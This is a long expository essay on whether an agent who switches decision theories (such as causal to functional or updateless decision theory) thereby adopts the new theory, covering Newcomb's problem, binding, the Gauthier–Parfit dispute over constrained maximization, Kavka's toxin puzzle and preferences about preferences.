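# Whether an agent that can replace itself with a better decision theory has thereby adopted that theory

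## The question and the ideas it rests on

A decision theory is a general account of which available act is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. With some decision theories, an agent can work out by the theory's own methods that she would do better to stop following it and choose in some other way. If she makes the change, the question is whether she now follows a different theory, still follows the old one and has taken a useful precaution, or fits neither description. Philosophers have argued about versions of this question since the 1970s, at first in connection with self-interest and keeping promises. Since the 2000s, researchers have also asked it about artificial agents that could rewrite their own programs.

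### One change, valued on two dates

Much of the discussion starts from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her, and it put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it expected her to one-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. The dollar amounts stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

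| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Now let the agent hear about the arrangement early. It is Monday. The predictor will examine her on Tuesday and fill the closed box or leave it empty, and she will choose on Wednesday. She follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. She also has some means of turning herself, today, into a person who will one-box on Wednesday. If she uses it, there is a 99% chance that the predictor will see what she has become and fill the box:

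0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she stays a two-boxer, the predictor will very probably see that instead, and she can hope for the million only if it makes a mistake:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

What she is like on Tuesday causes the prediction, so her act on Monday causes these differences, and CDT recommends the change, which is worth $979,000 to her. The predictor need not be very accurate. If its accuracy is *q*, the change pays whenever *q* × 1,000,000 exceeds *q* × 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000, which is true for any *q* above 50.05%.

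If the examination is moved back to Sunday and everything else stays the same, the closed box is already full or empty on Monday, and nothing the agent does to herself then will change that. If she gives probability *p* to its being full, she can expect *p* × $1,000,000 as a one-boxer and *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 as a two-boxer. Becoming a one-boxer would cost her $1,000 whatever the closed box holds, so CDT recommends against it. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor that made its prediction before the agent was born. Nothing she does in her life can influence that prediction, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, however good she is at committing herself.

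People with no training in the subject see that it matters when the predictor acts. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974) printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters about an earlier column. A number of readers wrote that they would try hard to settle on taking only the closed box if the predictor acted after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both boxes if it had acted earlier. Some added that, even after settling on the closed box, they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, which Nozick said gave the predictor too little credit.

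So merely resolving on Monday to one-box will not earn the agent the $990,000. If she still reasons by CDT on Wednesday, she will notice that the open box adds $1,000 to whatever she gets, and a competent predictor will have foreseen this. She needs to fix her later choice in advance so that she cannot reconsider it, which the literature calls binding. Schwarz (2022), in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

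The value of the change is uncontroversial when the agent knows which problem is coming. Schwarz also describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon fills the closed box only if it has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Any sensible agent takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those who have bound themselves to one-box in the original leave with $1,000, while those who have not leave with $1,001,000. An agent who might meet either case and does not know which cannot tell whether the change would leave her better off. One reader of Schwarz's post objected that ordinary life has many people who reward trustworthiness and very few vengeful demons. That may well be true, but it means that the value of becoming a one-boxer depends on which problems agents meet.

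### Four theories

CDT has three rivals that matter here, and the boxes are enough to introduce all of them. Meacham gives a formula that covers CDT and the oldest of the rivals. The expected utility of an act *a* is a weighted sum over every way *w* the world might be:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} cr(w : a)\, u(w)$$

Here *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values *w*, and *cr*(*w* : *a*) stands for a probability that connects *w* with the act *a*. The theories differ over which probability to use.

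CDT fills the placeholder with the agent's credence that *w* would come about if she did *a*. On Wednesday that gives the closed box the same chance of being full whichever act she considers, so she takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and it fills the placeholder with the ordinary conditional probability of *w* given *a*. The agent would be 99% confident that the closed box was full if she learned that she had one-boxed, and 99% confident that it was empty if she learned that she had two-boxed. One-boxing therefore scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The CDT agent reached the same figures on Monday, but the EDT agent reaches them on Wednesday, long after the prediction was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the difference between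 efficacious acts and merely auspicious ones.

An EDT agent has no need to change herself before an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If both boxes are transparent, however, she sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Her act then gives her no evidence about what the boxes contain, so EDT recommends taking both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so she gets only $1,000. Meacham points out that an EDT agent who could bind herself would do so before seeing the boxes, and would end up rich. The question of what an agent becomes when she changes her way of choosing therefore arises for EDT as well as CDT.

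Functional decision theory (FDT) says that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both display 7336. Similarly, the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so it reaches the same answer she does. An FDT agent on Wednesday therefore considers only two scenarios, one-boxing with the box very probably full and two-boxing with it very probably empty, and she prefers the first.

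So far FDT has recommended the same choices as EDT, for different reasons. They disagree in the smoking lesion problem, an invented case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard form of EDT, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under FDT she smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so nothing about it depends on her decision. To show that this problem differs from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat a thought experiment that Yudkowsky gave in 2010. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box, in force before the prediction, and one not to smoke, in force before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it causes a more favorable prediction, and declines the second because it causes nothing she wants.

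Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) sets out the idea for an artificial agent that knows its own source code. When the agent receives an input, it considers what would follow if its program gave one output or another to that input, and it still takes into account the possibilities that the input seems to rule out. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a version with two stages: the algorithm first works out the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, then looks up its acts in that mapping. In Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, one-boxing looks best from the start, at $990,000 against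 $11,000 for two-boxing. With transparent boxes, a UDT agent who sees the full million still doesn't take the $1,000, because leaving it was part of the policy that made a full box likely.

In Dai's own, starker example, an agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying seems to gain the agent nothing. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both CDT and EDT agents refuse, though either would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The UDT agent pays. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average (half of $0 plus half of $10,100), while a policy of refusing leaves the agent with $100.

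None of these theories has won general acceptance. Of the first 148 letters that reached *Scientific American*, 89 favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Causal decision theorists usually answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what agents do, whatever their reasons, and that whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute.

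### Standards, procedures and dispositions

Saying that an agent "follows CDT" can mean several things, and a distinction from moral philosophy helps separate them. Critics of utilitarianism used to object that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives the usual reply that most utilitarians offer their principle as a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right whether or not anyone reasons by it. They do not offer it as a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all said something similar.

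The same entry gives an example from investing. A good investment is one with a high total return, but an investor who tries to pick the shares with the highest return may well do worse than one who buys an index fund. The best procedure by the standard of total return can therefore be one that makes no reference to it. The example extends to dispositions, which are settled tendencies to choose a certain way in certain kinds of case. The investor might benefit from a tendency to hold on to her investment when the market falls. On a particular day, holding may be the wrong choice by the standard of total return, but she may still be better off as someone who always does it. She still judges investments by total return, which is why she bought the fund.

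In Newcomb's problem, this distinction allows a causal decision theorist to hold that one-boxing is irrational even though it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, if she can do it in time. The Stanford entry on CDT sets out this position and infers that an agent who arrives unprepared and takes both boxes may have failed to prepare as she should, but still chooses rationally given her circumstances. The position involves no contradiction, but whether it is stable and whether a true theory should endorse itself are separate questions.

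Philosophers generally use "CDT" to mean a standard, while writers on artificial agents more often mean an algorithm that picks acts by estimating their effects. The two groups can therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether she has "abandoned CDT". Knowing an agent's disposition also doesn't reveal her procedure. An EDT agent and an FDT agent are both disposed to one-box, but they reason differently, and a person who has bound herself to one-box may do so without any reasoning.

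### What "has adopted the new theory" could mean

Suppose Monday's agent has made her change, and someone says she has adopted FDT. The statement could mean four things, and whether it is true may depend on which one is meant.

It could mean that she judged the switch worth making. This is a claim only about Monday, and the calculation above is enough to make it true. She used only CDT in that calculation. She compared the effects of two available acts, and the one with better effects happened to be altering herself.

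A separate claim is that on Wednesday the new procedure produces her acts. Whether it does depends on what she did to herself. In Schwarz's account of binding, the agent turns her later self into something like an automaton, which takes one box by carrying out a plan, without deciding to take it. Such an agent is not using a new decision theory. She might instead have rebuilt her way of deciding, so that on Wednesday she asks which output of her algorithm would be best. An agent might also run the new procedure without ever having judged it worth adopting, if somebody else had installed it.

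Saying that she has adopted the new theory could also mean that she now accepts it as the true standard of rightness. That would be a change of belief, which does not always accompany a change of behaviour. Parfit (1984) discusses people who would be better off if they sometimes acted against their own interests. He distinguishes those who could change their dispositions while keeping their beliefs about rationality from those who could not. People who cannot make themselves disposed to do what they think irrational would first have to come to believe a different theory, which might or might not be correct.

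The last possibility is that her acts match those of the new theory in every possible case. This is very demanding, since an agent who has bound herself to one-box on Wednesday matches FDT in that case and perhaps in no other. Even the procedure that a CDT agent would choose for herself on Monday, if she could choose any at all, need not match FDT when the prediction was made on Sunday, because according to CDT she gains nothing by giving up the $1,000 there. Complete agreement in behaviour would still not settle how she chooses. An enormous table of situations and acts, copied from an FDT agent, would match FDT everywhere without performing any of its reasoning. Jesse Clifton and a co-author make a parallel point about Bayesian decision theory. The familiar arguments from sure loss show at most that an agent should behave *as if* she were a Bayesian, which leaves open how she makes up her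 mind.

Three people who all leave the $1,000 behind on Wednesday can therefore stand in different relations to FDT. The first bound herself on Monday to leave it, and thinks as she does so that she is acting irrationally. The second never altered herself. She read the arguments for FDT years ago, found them convincing, and has reasoned that way since. The third installed the whole FDT procedure on Monday because she concluded from CDT that she would gain by it. She reasons by FDT fluently, but if anyone asks her what makes an act rational, she still answers that it is the act's causal effects. Philosophers disagree about whether she can keep giving that answer.

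## Whether a disposition worth acquiring makes its acts rational: Gauthier and Parfit, 1975 to 2001

The best-known version of this disagreement is between the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit, and it concerns promises and threats. Gauthier argued in "Reason and Maximization" (1975) and *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it pays to be disposed to choose in a certain way, then choosing in that way is rational, even on an occasion when it leaves the agent worse off. Parfit agreed that such dispositions can be worth acquiring but denied that this makes the acts rational. Gauthier's view implies that someone who has good reason to install a new way of choosing should also accept it as the standard for her acts, while Parfit's allows her to install it and still consider the resulting acts irrational.

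### Why it pays to keep agreements

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home, but he can pay it only when they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The stranger can see this too, and she leaves him in the desert. He cannot solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. He would have been better off as a person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

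Gauthier made the point about a wider class of cases, those with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With some illustrative numbers, one person's payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
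| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the two kinds of agent that Gauthier compared. A straightforward maximizer always does what has the highest expected value for her, so she keeps an agreement only when she expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair cooperative arrangement as long as she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. If she expects the other person to defect, she defects too.

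Whether a constrained or a straightforward maximizer does better depends on how well other people can read them. Suppose a partner judges an agent's character correctly with probability *p*, cooperates with anyone he takes for a constrained maximizer, and defects against everyone else. Suppose also that the agent can tell what the partner is about to do. A constrained maximizer then gets 2 when the partner reads her correctly and 1 when he misjudges her, for an average of 1 + *p*. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when the partner reads her correctly and 3 when he misjudges her, for an average of 3 − 2*p*. The constrained maximizer does better if *p* is above two thirds.

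Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Parfit pointed out that without some such assumption, it would be best to seem trustworthy and cheat. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works for a single chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers, but that when two rational people choose their dispositions at the same time, each taking the other into account, both end up constrained only under very demanding assumptions. The dispute with Parfit does not depend on any of this, since Parfit was willing to suppose that nobody can deceive anyone.

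With that granted, Gauthier's argument runs as follows.

1. Other people will keep a straightforward maximizer out of profitable agreements.
2. They will let a constrained maximizer in, and she will gain more from the agreements than it costs her to keep them.
3. So the disposition of a constrained maximizer is the rational one to have.
4. If a fully rational agent's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are the choices that come from them.
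5. So it is rational to keep a costly agreement, and constrained maximization is the correct theory of rational choice.

The first three steps concern which dispositions are beneficial to have, and the fourth draws a conclusion about acts from these. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls the fourth step the Inheritance Principle, because under it acts inherit their rationality from the disposition that produces them. The words "fully rational" exclude cases like that of a wishful thinker. Gauthier accepted that she might do well to follow a rule that discounts her own hopes, and that this does not make every act under the rule rational. She needs the rule only because her reasoning is faulty, whereas a constrained maximizer's reasoning is not.

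MacIntosh notes in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier thought this argument justified voluntary compliance with morality from instrumental rationality alone, that is, from reasoning about how to get whatever one wants.

Darwall noticed a way to accept the first two steps and keep the old theory. For Gauthier, utility measures how far a person satisfies her preferences, whatever they are. Someone who came to prefer keeping her agreements would be just as welcome a partner, and she would still be a straightforward maximizer. (MacIntosh later made his own proposal for changing one's desires.) Darwall's approach does not help the kind of theory Parfit was defending, on which the rational act is the one that makes a person's life go best over time. A strong wish to cooperate today may not be enough to make cooperating best for her in the long run.

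### Rational irrationality

The Self-interest Theory, as Parfit calls it, gives each person one ultimate aim, that her own life go as well as possible, and counts an act as irrational if she believes it will be worse for her. Under this theory, people who would be better off trustworthy should become trustworthy if they can. But becoming trustworthy and keeping a costly promise next month are separate acts, so the first can be rational and the second irrational without contradiction.

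Parfit argues that this theory of rationality can sensibly recommend becoming less rational, because it gives people the aim of having good lives, and being rational is part of that aim only if it makes their lives better. His example is Kate, a writer who believes that only happiness matters to how well her life goes. Her strongest desire is to write good books, which makes her work rewarding but also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. By her own theory, each bout of overwork is irrational, but it would also be irrational to rid herself of the desire that causes it. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, and he thinks Kate can be complacent about it.

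Gauthier had assumed that people who accept the Self-interest Theory would maximize with every act. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, completed in 1994 and published in 2001, Parfit points out that people who can change their dispositions cannot do this. If they pass up an advantageous disposition, they act irrationally then, and if they acquire it, they will act irrationally later. Acquiring it is better for them, so the theory recommends it. Gauthier and Parfit therefore agree that such a person should acquire the disposition, and disagree only about whether to call her later acts rational.

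On Parfit's view, Kate can always avoid acting irrationally in the sense that "ought implies can" requires, because she could work less if she wanted to enough. One might object that she cannot always do so given the desires she has, and that a theory cannot demand the impossible. But if "ought implies can" required more than Parfit says, anyone who believes that desires cause acts would have to conclude that nobody ever acts irrationally.

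### The robber and the coconut

Parfit also adapted a case from the economist Thomas Schelling that he thought would make everyone admit that a rational change can lead to irrational acts. An armed man breaks into a house and gives the owner five minutes to open his safe, or he will start shooting the owner's children. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the owner opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He reels around the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber, for that reason, to kill them. Threats are useless against a man in this state, so the robber can only flee.

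Taking the drug was plainly rational, and it would be irrational for the owner to leave the drugged state while the robber is there. But according to Parfit, what the owner does in that state is still irrational.

Darwall thinks Gauthier could have agreed, because the Inheritance Principle is about dispositions to choose according to a principle, and a man on this drug is not choosing according to any principle. But in an essay for the collection *Reading Parfit*, Gauthier maintained that the madness was the rational disposition for the situation and that the acts it led to were rational. He added that the crazy acts do the owner some good, since they convince the robber that threats will not work.

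Parfit removed that benefit by changing the story so that the robber watches the owner drink and already knows what the drug does. The owner's behaviour now has only bad effects. The owner burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. For Gauthier these acts are still rational, because they come from an advantageous disposition. Even Hume, who is known for asking very little of rational agents, required them to be trying to achieve their aims, and the owner is trying to defeat his. Darwall's restriction would have let Gauthier avoid this result, but it does not help with Parfit's other example, in which the agent follows a clear principle.

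Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has become a person who carries out every threat he makes, so he can force the other to work for him. The captive's only escape is to become someone who ignores all threats and is known to do so. He succeeds, and his slavery ends because threatening him is now pointless. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless the captive gives him a coconut. The captive ignores the threat, and the man carries it out, killing them both.

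Parfit used this case to press Gauthier on what makes it rational to act on a disposition. Gauthier's early answer was principle (A): it is rational if the agent acquired the disposition because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better. The captive reasonably believed this, so (A) implies that he is right to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted that conclusion in 1986.

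Gauthier later retreated to principle (B), which adds that the agent must *still* have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. When the captive hears the threat, he learns that becoming a threat-ignorer was a terrible mistake, so under (B) he no longer has to ignore the threat.

Parfit then altered the case again, supposing that the captive would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life better on the whole, even if it kills him today, and (B) again implies that he should refuse. To rule out the thought that death would be better than slavery, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the captive needs only to hand over a coconut to be free. It is very hard to see why he should die because a disposition once saved his life. Even Gauthier would have to say that the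 captive should now get rid of the disposition if he can. If keeping it would be irrational, there seems to be no reason why acting on it should be rational.

The natural repair is principle (C), that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that *having it now* is making one's life go better. The captive can then hand over the coconut. Gauthier also seemed to rely on (C) in discussing the robber, since the owner's madness is useful only while the robber is in the house.

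But (C) rules out the conclusion that Gauthier wanted most. Being trustworthy benefits someone while other people are deciding whether to make an agreement with her. By the time she has to keep the agreement, she already has what she wanted from it. Her trustworthiness is still useful if she is negotiating another agreement at the time. In other cases she could break her promise quickly and in secret, and she would be better off if she stopped being trustworthy just long enough to do so. According to (C), it is then rational to break it. The stranded driver is in this position when he reaches his front door, provided nobody else will find out that he broke his promise.

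Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, so it cannot be irrational of her to keep it. Parfit answers that if the captive tries to hand over the coconut and finds that he cannot bring himself to do it, his inability may excuse him from some criticism, but it does not make his refusal rational. Gauthier had already conceded this when he gave up (A).

The three principles also differ on Newcomb's problem. An agent who turned herself into a one-boxer on Monday has good reason to think on Wednesday that the change made her rich. Under (A) and (B), she is rational to leave the $1,000. Under (C) she has no such defence, because the prediction has already been made and from now on the disposition can only cost her money.

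### Kagan's dilemma

Some people could become trustworthy only by changing their beliefs about rationality as well as their dispositions, and under the Self-interest Theory they should do so. Parfit imagines them going to hypnotists to have their beliefs changed. The hypnotists would also have to make them forget the treatment, because people cannot keep believing something if they remember acquiring the belief only because it was useful. If everyone were in this position, the theory would be self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard everyone should believe some other theory.

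In his original argument, Gauthier took this kind of recommendation as support for the new theory. He began with the view that an act is rational if it is best for the agent, argued that people who believe this would do better to believe in constrained maximization, and concluded that constrained maximization is true.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested an objection in a letter to Parfit, who made it central to his reply. The objection is that even if the Self-interest Theory recommends believing constrained maximization, this does not support constrained maximization. If the Self-interest Theory is true, constrained maximization is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it does not matter what it recommends believing. A false theory might recommend believing that the Earth is flat, and this would be no evidence about the shape of the Earth.

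Parfit did not think self-effacement was a fault in a theory either. The Self-interest Theory is about what people have reason to do. If they follow it, stop believing it and have better lives as a result, it has not failed in its own terms. Parfit saw no reason to assume that the best theory must recommend itself, though we might hope that it would, since the truth would then be simpler. Some later decision theorists have disagreed and made "No Self-Effacement" a premise of their arguments.

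Kagan's dilemma is decisive against any argument that uses the old theory as a premise for the new one. Darwall argues that Gauthier's book contains another argument that does not use this premise. Gauthier identifies rationality with maximizing utility at the level of dispositions, and he counts acts as rational only because of the dispositions they express. He describes an agent who uses the old theory to choose a disposition, but he calls this a heuristic device. On this reading, Gauthier never assumes that the old theory is true of acts, so the dilemma does not arise. But he then needs some other reason for evaluating dispositions before acts.

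### Starting from the aim

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to provide one. He starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible and asks how it should shape a person's reasons for acting. His main example comes from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's two weeks from now, and each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped her she will have nothing to gain by helping in return. If she looks only at what each act will bring about, she knows she will not return the help. She therefore cannot sincerely promise to return it, and she harvests alone.

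Gauthier concludes that she has misunderstood how her aim gives her reasons. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it serves her aim best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. This reverses the usual order, in which people judge a procedure by a standard for its results, as when they judge a method of forming beliefs by whether it leads to true ones. Gauthier denies that acts have any such standard independent of how the agent deliberates.

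Gauthier holds that a rational person keeps a commitment if keeping it leaves her no worse off than if she had never made it. Suppose she offers $100 for an object when she should have known that the owner would take $50. She should still pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to her, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer. But if she promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise, because she would have been better off not making it.

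This argument escapes Kagan's dilemma, since Gauthier never relies on the old theory's verdicts about acts. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts* answers a companion essay of Gauthier's, but it discusses the same change of strategy. Parfit suspects that the real argument is still that we would be better off if we accepted Gauthier's view, which would show only that the belief is useful. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. If such a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, this would not make the belief true.

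That objection does not quite fit *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier defends his view differently. He thinks that if the orthodox account is correct, rational deliberation defeats its own aim, and that it must be a mistake to accept this when an account without the defect is available. Parfit replies that good reasoning about evidence can also make us worse off, if someone rewards bad reasoning. We could avoid this result by declaring that whatever reasoning benefits us is rational, but nobody would think this an improvement. So it is not obvious that a theory of rational action should guarantee that being rational benefits us.

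Gauthier's own account does not guarantee it either. Carrying out a threat that has failed normally leaves a person worse off than if she had never made it, so his test counts carrying it out as irrational. A rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat, even when a sincere threat would have worked. Gauthier admits that this undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. Some promises have the same problem. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, and that harvesting alone is worth 5. A firm promise to return the help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, which is better than harvesting alone. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her with 0 when she could have had 5 by harvesting alone, so his test no longer requires her to keep it. The only promise she can sincerely make is to help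 if things turn out well. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who turns it down because he gets 9 by working alone.

Gauthier partly repairs this by letting the agent adopt general policies and compare keeping to a policy with never having had it. The gains from many successful threats may then outweigh the losses from one that fails. He still has to exclude what he calls apocalyptic threats, whose execution would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit him. He concedes that no account of reasons can ensure that an agent who acts on them does best as judged from every point in time. This weakens his case against the orthodox view, because people who follow either theory are now sometimes worse off for it. The policy test also seems to bring back the trouble with (B). The captive whose policy of ignoring threats saved his life years ago is better off for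 having adopted it, even if he dies today because he ignores a threat over a coconut.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case that differs from most of these in that nobody wants the later act done. In the earlier cases, the stranger wants her reward and the neighbour wants his crops in. Here, a billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she will be free to change her mind and not drink.

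The woman cannot get the money by planning to change her mind after midnight, because then at midnight she does not intend to drink. The agent in Newcomb's problem could look for a way to bind herself, but the billionaire's contract rules this out. The woman may not hire a hypnotist, or arrange to be killed or to lose all her money if she fails to drink. She has to form the intention by ordinary means, and she knows that tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Her excellent reasons to *intend* to drink are not reasons to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting and beliefs depend on evidence.

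Gauthier holds that she should form the intention and then drink. He imagines that she could have herself strapped to a couch all night with a tube in her mouth that releases the toxin in the morning, and that the billionaire would accept this as proof of her intention. Most people would put up with the night for a million dollars. Making up her mind to drink gets her the same million without the night on the couch, so it must be at least as rational.

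This shows that making sure she drinks would be worth a great deal to her, which Parfit could accept, but not that she should drink when her hands are free and the money is already in the bank.

In his writing on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued more generally that nobody can consistently adopt a policy and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis disagreed, because he thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack and still irrational to do it. Parfit sided with Lewis. He argued that a useful policy of this kind succeeds because of the intention or disposition, while the acts are unwelcome side effects. If the benefits did depend on the acts, the acts would not be bad for the agent. One can accept some side effects for the sake of a good policy without having to call them good in themselves, and likewise without having to call them rational. Drinking the toxin is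 an especially clear example, since the billionaire pays the agent whether or not she drinks.

Kavka's toxin puzzle shows that changing one's behaviour and accepting a new standard can have different rewards. The owner in the robbery only had to change his behaviour, not believe that it made sense. But if Kavka is right about intentions, a woman who believes that drinking the toxin would be irrational cannot collect the million, while a woman who sincerely accepts Gauthier's theory can. Accepting the theory might therefore pay a great deal, but that would not be evidence for it, any more than the demon's rewards are.

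### Acts first or persons first

Darwall thinks the underlying disagreement between Gauthier and Parfit is about where a theory of rationality should begin. Parfit begins with an aim and evaluates acts, dispositions, beliefs and changes to any of them by how well each serves that aim. On this view, there is no reason to expect a good disposition to produce only good acts. Utilitarians have long held a similar view about morality, that the right act may be one that a person with the best possible character would not perform.

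Gauthier begins with a picture of a fully rational person and holds that an act is rational because such a person would choose it. For someone who starts there, the Inheritance Principle defines what it is for an act to be rational, so it is not a generalization that might have exceptions. This may explain why Parfit's counterexamples moved Gauthier less than Parfit expected. Ethics has similar views. Aristotle's followers often explain right action by what a virtuous person would do, and Darwall reads Kant as deriving moral principles from an account of the good will.

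But Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier's rational person is the one whose dispositions best satisfy her own preferences. If serving that end is what makes a disposition rational, it is unclear why it should not make an act rational too, which would bring back the theory Gauthier wanted to replace. He could define a rational act as one that comes from the best disposition. But the woman with the toxin in her hand could then agree that drinking it is "rational" in this sense and still ask whether she should drink it. If all that matters in the end is how well she satisfies her preferences, she should not.

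Darwall suggests that anyone who wants to put persons first should describe the rational person without reference to any such end. In his own sketch, which follows Kant and the political philosopher John Rawls, rational acts are those that fit the principles self-governing agents would choose for everyone from an impartial standpoint. This keeps the link between rational persons and rational acts, but it does not support Gauthier's original argument from self-interest to keeping promises. If an agent adopted a new way of choosing because she calculated that it would benefit her, that calculation would not show that her new principles were correct. She would have to show that any rational agent could accept them for everyone.

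## Changing what one wants instead of how one chooses, 1971 to 2013

Gauthier proposed changing how people choose while leaving their aims alone. An agent could instead go on choosing whatever best satisfies her desires but acquire new desires, so that she most wants to keep a promise or leave the $1,000 behind. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defended this solution from the late 1980s until 2013. It assumes that people can have preferences about their own preferences, an idea that three writers had developed in the 1970s.

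### Preferences about preferences

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains free will in terms of desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* describes a second-order volition as "a wanting that something be your will". An unwilling addict wants the drug, but she also wants to refrain and wants to be moved by the desire to refrain. When she takes the drug, her will is not the one she wants, so according to Frankfurt it is not free. A "wanton" addict may have the same cravings, but she does not care which of her desires moves her.

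Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug himself so that he can understand them better. He does not want to take it, and he hopes the craving will never move him to.

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey supplied a notation. His article "Preference among Preferences" opened The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* issue (1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory, which is a form of EDT, an agent ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true. "She smokes" is one such proposition. "She prefers smoking to not smoking" is another, so it has a place in the same ranking. If *S* stands for smoking, Jeffrey's reluctant smoker has both of these preferences:

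$$S \;\text{pref}\; \lnot S$$

$$(\lnot S \;\text{pref}\; S) \;\text{pref}\; (S \;\text{pref}\; \lnot S)$$

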